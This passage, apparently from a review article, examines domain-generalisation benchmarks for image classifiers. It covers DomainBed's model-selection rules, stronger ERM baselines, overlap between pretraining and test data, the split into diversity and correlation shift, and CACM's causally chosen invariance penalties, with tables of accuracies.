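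This happened in DomainBed, where ERM was right 10.0% of the time on the domain with reversed colours and IRM 10.2%. The averages in the table are higher, at about 52%, because they include tests on the other two domains. In those tests, the training data include the reversed domain, so colour agrees with the label in at most half of the pooled training data and even ERM learns to use shape.

Leave-one-domain-out validation does not solve the problem. A colour model trained on one of the two domains without reversed colours is right 80% or 90% of the time on the other, so it still beats the shape model. The rule can also fail when one of the two training domains has reversed colours. A model that learns colour from either domain then does very badly on the other, and a model that has learned nothing scores higher, at 50%. ERM's average on Colored MNIST under this rule was 36.7%, the average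 of 50%, 50% and 10%, so both failures probably occurred.

| Method | Colored MNIST: training-domain | Colored MNIST: leave-one-out | Colored MNIST: test-domain | All datasets: training-domain | All datasets: leave-one-out | All datasets: test-domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 39.7 | 58.6 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 40.7 | 57.0 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
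| MMD | 51.5 | 36.8 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 40.3 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 51.8 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |

With test-domain validation, IRM and V-REx were about ten points more accurate than ERM on Colored MNIST. The hyperparameter search had therefore found settings at which these penalties worked, but they could not be identified with either of the other selection rules. This comparison is fairer than the original IRM experiment, in which only IRM was tuned using the test domain.

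Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's headline claim is that no method beats ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three model-selection rules. This is wrong for leave-one-domain-out validation, where CORAL leads by 1.8 points. The largest part of this lead comes from Terra Incognita, where CORAL reached 46.3% (standard error 1.7) and ERM 41.4% (standard error 1.4).

Test-domain validation leaks information because the choice of model depends on labels that a real user would not have. To limit the leak, DomainBed checks each of the 20 models only once, at the end of training. ERM still gained 2.1 points on average, almost entirely from Terra Incognita, Colored MNIST and PACS. This limit can also make scores too low, because it rules out early stopping.

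Yu and colleagues suggest choosing one model for several test domains, because settings that happen to suit one domain are less likely to suit them all. They tested this on *NICO++* (2023), a dataset of photographs in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. In one group of three test domains, test-domain selection raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each domain had its own model and by 0.72 when all three shared one. In another group, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10.

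Some leakage is unavoidable in public benchmarks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the evaluation of domain generalisation contradictory, because researchers repeatedly test on the same "unseen" domains and keep the ideas that work there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude, more practically, that a method is incomplete unless its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

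### The search budget

Twenty trials may be too few for methods with many settings. On the photographic datasets, ERM has four settings (learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay). DANN has at least eight more, including the size of its domain classifier and how often to update it, so 20 trials cover its possible combinations much less thoroughly. Good settings can also be rare. In the V-REx experiments with unequal class frequencies, only 4.4% of random settings did better than chance, and at that rate a search of 20 trials would miss all of them about 41% of the time.

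Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reply that running more than 20 trials did not improve their results significantly. This may be because most of the methods behave like ERM when the penalty weight is small, so they can score reasonably well without a long search. A larger search would also help only if the selection rule could select a good model from the results. On Colored MNIST, training-domain validation would reject the model that relies on shape, however many trials were run.

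A negative result from testing methods under one protocol holds only for the setting tested. Another implementation or set of datasets could favour a different method.

### A stronger version of ordinary training

Later work raised ERM's accuracy by much more than the penalties had. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) added several general techniques to ERM that do not require domain labels, and measured average accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets not based on MNIST. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

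| Change | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| ERM | 63.7% |
| Average the network's weights over the course of training | 66.0% |
| Train on the held-out 20% as well | 66.5% |
| Train four times as long | 67.0% |
| Train the new final layer first | 67.3% |
| Use held-out data to find the best training length, then retrain on everything | 67.6% |
| Start from weights trained with AugMix | 68.9% |

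AugMix trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and for artificially altered copies of it. This is also a form of invariance, but to known alterations rather than to differences between domains.

The choice of initial weights mattered more than the choice of penalty. With the same architecture and training procedure, average accuracy was 68.4% with AugMix weights but 62.3% with weights that are more accurate on ImageNet. This result contradicts Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's conjecture that accuracy on ImageNet would largely determine how well a pretrained network generalises to new domains.

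Copying older results into a new table can also make comparisons misleading. In the improved-baseline paper, Teterwak and colleagues list averages of 64.2% for ERM and 64.5% for CORAL, but ERM's DomainNet result comes from the longer training schedule, while CORAL's is the original DomainBed figure. With SWAD, another method of averaging weights during training, ERM reached 66.9% and CORAL 67.3%. CORAL therefore kept its small advantage under a stronger training procedure, but weight averaging raised the results several times as much as the penalty did.

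ERM++ does not show that penalties are useless, because Teterwak and colleagues did not add CORAL or IRM to it. They did add MIRO, which keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, and the average rose to 69.4%. They also chose the AugMix weights for their accuracy on the test domains, which is a form of test-domain selection.

### Overlap between pretraining and test data

If the initial weights matter this much, a high test score may reflect what the network learned before it saw the training domains. Yu and colleagues investigated this by comparing two ways of using ERM to train a network pretrained on ImageNet. Linear probing trains only the final layer on the training domains, while fine-tuning trains the whole network.

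| Test domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| OfficeHome, photographs | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 50.3% | 51.1% |

The frozen features were at least as good as features adapted to the training domains on photographs, which resemble ImageNet, but much worse on sketches. Yu and colleagues conclude that many test scores mainly measure the pretrained features, and that a method could rank higher by preserving those features better.

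They recommend self-supervised pretraining, which still uses the ImageNet images but removes their class labels, the most direct form of overlap. With these weights, linear probing no longer beat fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence against leakage than it may appear, because self-supervised features can be less suitable for a linear classifier.

The next table gives their averages over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, NICO++ and DomainNet. The first column contains mostly published DomainBed results, and the other two come from their own runs. ViT-B/16 is a larger network with a different architecture.

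| Method | ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | ResNet-50, self-supervised | ViT-B/16, self-supervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| MMD | 65.8 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| GroupDRO | 67.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |

In the new runs, Fishr no longer outperformed ERM, and IRM trailed it by much less. CORAL led ERM by 2.1 points with the self-supervised ResNet-50 but by only 0.1 with the ViT. SWAD, which has no invariance penalty, was best in all three columns. MMD's low average with the ViT comes from its results on VLCS and NICO++, so its training remained fragile even with the lower penalty weights.

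Yu and colleagues support their recommendation by comparing these rankings with the ranking of methods trained from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.26 for pretraining with labels, and 0.58 and 0.60 for the two self-supervised versions. With only ten methods, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily arise by chance. The new runs also differed from the old ones in training length, learning-rate schedule and search procedure, so pretraining may not explain every change in rank.

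The overlap may be much larger for CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of images with captions. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, found that methods built on CLIP do well on the images CLIP had already learned to match to the right class name and poorly on the rest. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) likewise considers the standard datasets too easy for such models.

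More recent results on the standard datasets have not settled how the penalties rank. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, from June 2026, reports PACS accuracies of 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL, 81.4% for MMD and 81.1% for IRM. CORAL is slightly behind ERM here but was slightly ahead in DomainBed. MMD and IRM fall furthest behind ERM on sketches, where both reach 71.1% and ERM reaches 77.1%. On photographs, these three methods are within 0.2 points of each other.

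### Shifts met in practice

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that their own datasets were realistic. Someone who wants to classify cartoons can collect and label some, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may have no labelled scans of its own. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving scenes from different cities as better tests.

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts of this more practical kind. It includes Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals on which Galstyan and colleagues found that a frozen pretrained network did much better than one trained from scratch. It also includes FMoW, a set of satellite images showing 62 types of land use. Teterwak and colleagues used a version with five world regions as domains, where ERM++ raised average accuracy from 43.6% to 48.1% and improved accuracy in every region. The general techniques in ERM++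 therefore help on a dataset quite unlike those used to develop them.

Realistic shifts do not necessarily involve more spurious correlation for a penalty to correct. In FMoW, land-use frequencies differ between Africa and other regions, which could create a spurious correlation. But *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a dataset of synthetic images, notes that the standard FMoW test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer. The correlation does not reverse in the test images, so a model that relies on it may lose little accuracy.

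*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shifts to medical data to vary the strength of the spurious correlation. Domain-generalisation methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was extreme. In those cases, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance in a test domain where it was reversed. The other methods were still far less accurate than a model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

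In May 2026, Dong, Li and colleagues extended the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input. Their benchmark, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, covers nine methods, including ERM, on six datasets, and they trained 7,402 networks for it. They tried each method with its default settings and with ten random combinations of settings, and selected models by training-domain validation. The table shows some of the average accuracies, and its last column is for a model trained on the test domain itself. JAT uses gradient reversal to hide the domain, as DANN does.

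| Task | ERM | JAT | Best method | Trained on test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen actions, from video, sound and motion | 63.0 | 65.9 | 68.1 (SimMMDG) | 74.5 |
| Actions of humans, animals and cartoon figures, from the same inputs | 67.9 | 69.9 | 71.4 (CMRF) | 91.7 |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

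JAT, MOOSA and CMRF each had a higher average than ERM in all ten combinations of task and input types with several training domains. Dong and colleagues call the improvements over ERM marginal, which fits the sentiment results but not the gains of five points on kitchen actions and eight on motor faults. Each result averages only three training runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

The other main finding, that no method is best everywhere, has stronger support. MBCD was the best method for recognising kitchen actions from video and sound but the worst for motor faults, where it scored below ERM. Most of the methods that did well address problems specific to combined inputs, such as one input dominating the others, so their success is weak evidence about invariance penalties. JAT, the method closest to the penalties in DomainBed, consistently beat ERM, by 0.5 to 4.1 points, but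 was never the best.

### Whether the benchmarks test spurious correlation

Penalties such as IRM are meant for cases where a shortcut works in training and fails in the test domain. If a benchmark contains no such shortcut, a penalty can at best match ERM. *Spawrious* notes that DomainBed's datasets, apart from Colored MNIST, do not focus on spurious correlations. Even in Colored MNIST, only one of the three test domains reverses the training correlation, and that domain accounts for 1/21 of the seven-dataset average.

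Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose a way to check a benchmark for this problem. The check is to train many models and plot each one's accuracy in the training domains against its accuracy in the test domain. On many popular datasets the points lie close to a rising line, so models that do better in the training domains also do better in the test domain. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line".

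A harmful shortcut should produce the opposite pattern. On Colored MNIST, relying more on colour raises a model's training accuracy but lowers its accuracy in the test domain.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line, and in their view such datasets are misspecified as tests of robustness to spurious correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered image datasets from both DomainBed and WILDS, and that the researchers also found spurious correlations in a dataset of online comments.

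The same article gives a medical example of what these benchmarks can miss. A model meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert only after diagnosing the condition. It would do well on new images from patients already under treatment, but could miss the condition in undiagnosed patients.

Given these results, a penalty's failure to beat ERM on a misspecified DomainBed dataset does not show that it failed to remove harmful shortcuts, because the dataset does not test whether it can. ERM is still a sensible choice for anyone whose data resemble that dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues also recommend looking at each dataset separately, because an average can hide the few that do test for shortcuts.

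A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain harmful shortcuts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* uses a search method called OODSelect to find groups of test images for which the pattern does not hold. Because the method looks for such groups, finding them would be weak evidence on its own. But the images in each group have something recognisable in common, which makes it less likely that the groups are just collections of difficult images.

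A benchmark that lacks the pattern is not necessarily suitable either. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line*, noisy data and irrelevant features can together be enough to make test accuracy fall as training accuracy rises. A dataset might therefore pass the check only because many of its labels are wrong.

Benchmarks designed around spurious correlations also disagree on which methods are best. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published accuracies on the worst group of images in each dataset. Methods that did well on Waterbirds did only somewhat better than others on CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces, and tended to do worse on NICO++. Accuracy varied between methods by similar amounts on Waterbirds and NICO++, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so these two datasets don't disagree because one is too easy to separate the methods.

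## How the ranking changes with the kind of shift

Benchmarks may disagree about the best method because they contain different kinds of shift. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two. In a *diversity shift*, the test domain has feature values that never occur in training, as when a model trained on photographs and paintings has to classify sketches. In a *correlation shift*, the same feature values occur in training and test, but their link to the label changes, as it does for colour in Colored MNIST. *OoD-Bench* estimates how much of each shift common datasets contain, then ranks the methods separately for each kind.

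### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Let p be the distribution of the training data and q that of the test data. Ye and colleagues assume that the causal features occur in both and have the same relationship with the label in both. They also assume equal class proportions, which reweighting can ensure. The shift then comes from the non-causal features z. Let S be the set of values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T the set of values that occur in both. The two shifts are

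D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Each lies between 0 and 1. The square root reduces the weight of feature values that are rare in either distribution.

In the cows and camels example, z is the background. Half of the training photographs show pasture and half show desert. Cows appear in 90% of the pasture photographs and 10% of the desert ones. The table gives both shifts for three possible test sets, each with equal numbers of cows and camels.

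| Test photographs | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half pasture (10% cows), half desert (90% cows) | 0 | 0.8 |
| A quarter pasture and a quarter desert, with the same reversed link, and half beach | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| All beach | 1 | 0 |

Neither formula measures a change only in how often a feature appears. Suppose 10% of the training photographs and 50% of the test photographs show night scenes, and the time of day is unrelated to the label. Both shifts are then zero, although a model that has seen few night scenes may do badly on them.

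### How to estimate the shifts

Nobody has a list of the non-causal features in a photograph, so Ye and colleagues train a network to find features that differ between the training and test data:

1. Train the network on equal numbers of images from both, with balanced classes. It computes eight features from each image, and a classifier uses these features *and the label* to predict whether the image came from the training or the test data.
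2. Estimate the density of the features in each distribution, overall and within each class, by smoothing the observed values.
3. Draw 10,000 points from the combined features. Points where either density is almost zero count towards diversity shift, and points where both are clearly above zero count towards correlation shift.
4. Average the corresponding terms of the formulas over these points.

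The classifier needs the label because some features reveal the domain only in combination with it. In Colored MNIST, colour alone does not indicate the domain, but a red image with label 0 probably comes from the test domain.

To check the procedure, they built versions of Colored MNIST with one training domain, in which colour matched the label 10% of the time. As they raised the match in the test domain from 10% to 90%, the estimated correlation shift rose from 0 to 0.67, compared with the formula's 0 to 0.8 for colour. When they coloured the test digits blue instead, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93. An ordinary MMD between the training and test images was 1.00 for the blue digits but only 0.01 for the 90% match, because reversing the link between colour and label barely changes the distribution of the images.

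The estimates are less reliable for photographs. Ye and colleagues selected images from CelebA and NICO to create a correlation in each dataset. In CelebA, the label is hair colour and the spurious attribute is gender. In NICO, the label is animal or vehicle and the spurious attribute is the context (snow, forest, beach or grass). Applying the formula directly to gender and context, using their published image counts, gives a correlation shift of 0.44 for CelebA and 0.86 for NICO, compared with 0.75 for colour in Colored MNIST. Their estimates were 0.29 for CelebA, 0.24 for NICO and 0.55 for Colored MNIST. NICO should have the largest shift of the three but has the smallest estimate, perhaps because the network did not learn to recognise the contexts from about 4,000 images. For Camelyon17, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 with a standard error of 0.80, although the true value cannot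 exceed 1.

The procedure also requires labelled data from the test domain. Ye and colleagues suggest using the estimates to choose a suitable method, but anyone with such data could compare the methods on it directly. Without labels, one can only measure the shifts among the training domains and hope that the new domain differs in a similar way.

### Sixteen methods on two groups of datasets

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on seven datasets. PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 mainly contain diversity shift, while Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO mainly contain correlation shift. They modified the DomainBed code but kept its search procedure. They mostly used ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet. For NICO, they trained from scratch because the dataset overlaps with ImageNet, and for Colored MNIST they used a small two-layer network.

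On each dataset, a method scores +1 if its mean accuracy is above ERM's error bar (one standard error), −1 if below, and 0 if within it. Adding up the scores gives one total for each group. The tables show accuracy in per cent for ERM and the methods from earlier sections.

| Diversity shift | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 0 |
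| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | +2 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 0 |
| IGA | 80.9 | 63.6 | 41.3 | 95.1 | 0 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | −1 |
| V-REx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | −1 |
| GroupDRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | −1 |
| DANN | 81.1 | 62.9 | 39.5 | 94.9 | −2 |
| AND-mask | 79.5 | 62.0 | 39.8 | 95.3 | −2 |

| Correlation shift | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Score |
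| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
| V-REx | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |
| IRM | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| MMD | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
| CORAL | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 | −1 |
| IGA | 29.7 | 86.2 | 71.0 | −1 |
| AND-mask | 27.2 | 86.2 | 71.2 | −2 |
| DANN | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 | −3 |

MMD's score drops from +2 under diversity shift to −1 under correlation shift, while the scores of V-REx and GroupDRO rise from −1 to +1. RSC and SagNet, which are not in the tables, like MMD, score above zero under diversity shift and below zero under correlation shift. No method scores above zero under both. This fits Kaur and colleagues' theorem that the right constraint depends on how the spurious attribute relates to the label.

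But the pattern looks weaker in the accuracies than in the scores. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to 0.0, so CORAL's lead of 0.1 points there counts as +1, the same as IRM's lead of 30 points on Colored MNIST. MMD totals +2 because it leads ERM by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 points on three datasets and trails it by 4.3 points on Terra Incognita. Its average accuracy over the four datasets is 69.7%, lower than ERM's 70.5%.

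In the other group, V-REx and GroupDRO have positive scores only because of Colored MNIST. If CelebA and NICO were the only datasets, none of the 15 methods would have a positive total. IRM has the highest accuracy on Colored MNIST, but it is 1.8 points behind ERM on CelebA, and its lead on NICO is within ERM's error bar. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

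The two groups of datasets also differ in their model selection rules. Ye and colleagues used training-domain validation for PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, and test-domain validation for Colored MNIST and CelebA. For Camelyon17 and NICO, they used validation data from a distribution different from both the training and the test data. Test-domain validation can reject models that rely on the shortcut, but it makes the large gains on Colored MNIST depend on labels from the test domain. Without such labels, IRM showed no comparable gain in DomainBed. Part of the change in ranking may therefore come from the selection rule rather than the shift.

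Even on a single dataset, the kind of shift does not determine the ranking. On Terra Incognita, CORAL is 4.3 points behind ERM in these results but was 1.5 points ahead in DomainBed, which used a larger network. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that noise makes it unclear whether datasets with the same kind of shift show a compelling pattern. They also caution that a dataset with a large shift is not necessarily difficult. In their view, the measurements indicate only which methods are more likely to do well.

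### Creating the shifts instead of estimating them

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, built the shifts themselves, so they did not need to estimate them. They describe each image by its label and one other attribute, such as shape and colour. Only the frequencies of the combinations change between training and test data, while a blue square looks the same in both. In the test data, the attribute is independent of the label and all its values are equally common. The training data differ from this in one of three ways:

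| Shift | Training data | Example with shape as the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious correlation | The attribute goes with the label, apart from N extra images without the correlation | Each shape has its own colour |
| Low-data drift | Some attribute values appear in only N images | Very few blue shapes |
| Unseen data shift | Some attribute values never appear | No blue shapes |

Spurious correlation corresponds to correlation shift, and unseen data shift to diversity shift. Low-data drift is the change in frequency that the two formulas above do not measure. Under spurious correlation, N must be at least 1, because otherwise the data would not show whether the task is to recognise shape or colour.

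Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 networks on six datasets. Four show simple objects, such as coloured shapes or toys, under controlled conditions. The other two are iWildCam, a large collection of camera-trap images, and Camelyon17, which contains images of tissue from five hospitals. To create a spurious correlation in Camelyon17, they took almost all the healthy tissue from three hospitals and almost all the tumours from the other two.

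They tested 19 methods. Three are penalties from earlier sections (IRM, CORAL and DANN), with the attribute as the domain label. The rest include different network architectures, pretraining on ImageNet, and several forms of data augmentation. One form, based on CycleGAN, trains a second network to change an image's attribute while preserving everything else. For example, it can turn a red square into a blue one to produce combinations missing from the training data.

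This learned augmentation was the most consistent method under spurious correlation, and pretraining was the most consistent under low-data drift. Pretraining and standard augmentation (random cropping and colour changes) did best under unseen data shift. However, the best methods were augmentation and DANN for unseen hospitals in Camelyon17, and two other architectures for unseen locations in iWildCam.

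Augmentation worked when the alterations matched real differences between domains. Random colour changes were essential on two of the datasets with simple objects but reduced accuracy on Camelyon17. With less training data, standard augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation remained useful.

The penalties brought limited gains and were rarely much better than standard augmentation. DANN generally did best among them, mainly under low-data drift and unseen data shift. The experiments were a weak test of IRM, because Wiles and colleagues only tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 10. Ye and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 100,000, and successful runs on Colored MNIST have used weights in the tens of thousands. Under spurious correlation, Wiles and colleagues also selected models on data with the same correlation as the training set, which favours models that rely on that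 correlation.

Even the choice of label can change the result. The methods differed in accuracy when the task was to recognise a shape in an unseen colour, but every method was almost perfect when Wiles and colleagues asked for the colour of an unseen shape instead. Both tasks use the same images and the same kind of shift, so the kind of shift alone does not determine whether a task is hard or which method it needs.

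### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find that no method does best under every shift, but they differ on whether there has been progress over ERM. Wiles and colleagues say there has, mainly because of pretraining and augmentation. Ye and colleagues' ERM baseline already had these advantages, since they used augmentation and gave nearly all their networks ImageNet weights. The two conclusions are therefore compatible, because the improvements Wiles and colleagues found did not come mainly from the penalties.

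The results for DANN are harder to reconcile. Wiles and colleagues found that it was generally the best of the domain-generalisation methods, but Ye and colleagues found that it was one of the worst methods, with scores of −2 and −3. This may be because the domain label identifies exactly the attribute that changes in the datasets with simple objects. But the domains of PACS differ in many ways, and removing all these differences may also remove useful information.

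Ye and colleagues recommend investigating the kind of shift before designing or choosing a method. Wiles and colleagues agree that knowing the kind of shift helps, but they see no way to pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone. They recommend trying augmentation first, then learned augmentation if that does not help. They also recommend using pretraining in general.

### Revisions since 2021

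The original authors have since changed how they measure correlation shift. The *OoD-Bench* code repository gives new estimates from *OoDBench+*, a 2025 follow-up by Ye, Li, Wu and colleagues:

| Dataset | Diversity shift, 2021 | Diversity shift, revised | Correlation shift, 2021 | Correlation shift, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
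| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

Under the new formula, diversity shift and correlation shift add up to the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, applied here to the joint distribution of the label and the non-causal features. If the diversity formula is unchanged, correlation shift must now include changes in frequency alone. The night-scene example would then have a correlation shift of about 0.11 instead of 0, even though no correlation changes.

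Most datasets stay in the same category, but OfficeHome no longer has more diversity shift than correlation shift. Without OfficeHome, MMD's score under diversity shift would fall from +2 to +1.

The change in the estimate for ImageNet-V2 matters more. ImageNet-V2 is a second test set for ImageNet that looks almost the same as the original, yet networks do worse on it. The first estimate was high, which suggested that a hidden correlation shift was the cause. Ye and colleagues supported this with a small experiment in which ERM reached 32.4%, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%, the reverse of their order under diversity shift. But ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, which is very few for estimating densities. When the researchers merged the 1,000 classes into 400, the estimate was only 0.06. Correlation shift is therefore a much less convincing explanation for the reversed order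 than it first seemed.

Other researchers have kept the two categories. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses them to interpret its DomainBed results and says that CORAL fails on Colored MNIST because it ignores the labels. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) apply the categories to tables of numerical data in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, but test only diversity shift. They held out a connected region of the input space as the test set. On 22 datasets, a model made of smooth curves lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees. Their definition of diversity shift is broader than the original because the held-out region can involve causes of the label as well as non-causal features.

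Other papers divide shifts differently. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) separates covariate shift from concept shift, which usually mean changes in P(X) and in P(Y | X) respectively. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) uses covariate shift, spurious correlation and label shift (a change in class proportions, which Ye and colleagues remove by reweighting). It trains a selector on many examples of shifts to predict a suitable method from properties of a dataset, such as its size and how unbalanced its features are. The approach relies on the conjecture that such a selector can generalise to new but related shifts, and it mainly addresses datasets that record the spurious attribute.

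Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, let the choice of input variables vary between domains. Their method uses unlabelled inputs from the new domain to choose the variables, and it may keep a spurious one if the shift has left its link to the label intact. In simulations and two applications, it predicted better than any fixed choice they compared it with, including using only the causal or invariant variables. Because it needs data from the new domain, it is a form of domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation.

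## Choosing the penalty from knowledge of how the data arose

If the right constraint depends on how a spurious attribute came to be related to the label, someone who knows this history can use it to choose the constraint. In *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues use recorded attribute values during training to enforce independences that follow from a causal graph. Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), an algorithm by Kaur and colleagues, extends the idea to several attributes at once, each with any number of values.

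### How CACM works

CACM needs the attribute values of every training example, but not of test examples. The user states how each attribute relates to the label, choosing from the four relations in the theorem. CACM then adds an MMD penalty for the constraint that the causal features satisfy under that relation:

| Relation | What the penalty compares | Within |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | Features from different domains | The whole domain |
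| Causal | Features of examples with different attribute values | Each class in each domain |
| Confounded | Features of examples with different attribute values | Each domain |
| Selected | Features of examples with different attribute values | Each class in each domain |

The total penalty is the sum of the attributes' penalties, each with its own weight λ. If none of the four relations fits, the user can supply a causal graph. For every observed variable, CACM then checks whether d-separation implies that it is independent of the causal features. If not, CACM looks for a set of other variables that would make it independent when conditioned on.

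In Colored MNIST, colour is a causal attribute. Within each domain and label, the penalty compares red images with green ones, which gives four comparisons.

Comparing images of different colours is a much more sensitive test than comparing domains. Suppose a model uses only colour, and take the images with label 1. C-MMD compares a domain in which 90% of them are red with one in which 80% are. CACM compares images that are all red with images that are all green, a difference 10 times as large, so the squared MMD is 100 times as large. Kaur and colleagues trained on batches of 64 images per domain, of which about 32 have label 1. In a sample that small, a difference of 10 percentage points could easily arise by chance.

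### Results on images

Kaur and colleagues compared CACM with 15 other methods, including ERM. They modified two of the datasets to contain a causal attribute, an independent one, or both. In their version of MNIST, the digits are rotated by 15 and 60 degrees in the training domains and by 90 degrees in the test domain. Small NORB contains photographs of toys in five categories. Lighting corresponds to the category in 90% and 95% of the training images but is unrelated to it in the test domain, while the azimuth (the horizontal viewing angle) varies independently of the category. For Waterbirds, they added darkness or rain as an independent attribute and measured accuracy on the worst group.

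| Dataset and attributes | ERM | Best other method | CACM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, colour | 30.9% | 50.0% (IRM) | 70.4% |
| MNIST, rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% (CORAL) | 62.4% |
| MNIST, colour and rotation | 25.2% | 49.3% (IRM with bottleneck) | 54.1% |
| Small NORB, lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% (IRM) | 85.4% |
| Small NORB, azimuth | 78.6% | 80.4% (Mixup) | 80.5% |
| Small NORB, lighting and azimuth | 64.0% | 64.2% (MLDG) | 69.6% |
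| Waterbirds, background | 66.0% | 78.5% (DANN) | 84.5% |
| Waterbirds, background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% (Mixup) | 70.5% |

Mixup trains on blends of images, and MLDG simulates new domains during training.

CACM's large gains all involve a causal attribute. On rotation alone, every method scored between 60.6% and 62.5%. The right constraint there is marginal invariance, which MMD, DANN and CORAL also enforce, but none of them was clearly better than ERM. With both colour and rotation, only CACM beat the 50% expected from guessing, by just four points.

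Kaur and colleagues then kept the lighting labels and varied the constraint:

| Features independent of lighting | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each domain | 76.2% |
| Within each class | 79.7% |
| Within each class in each domain | 85.4% |

Only the last constraint is right for this dataset, because the domains contain different toys, so the causal features differ between them. In Colored MNIST, the digits come from the same distribution in every domain, and comparing images within domains made little difference (70.4% against 69.7%).

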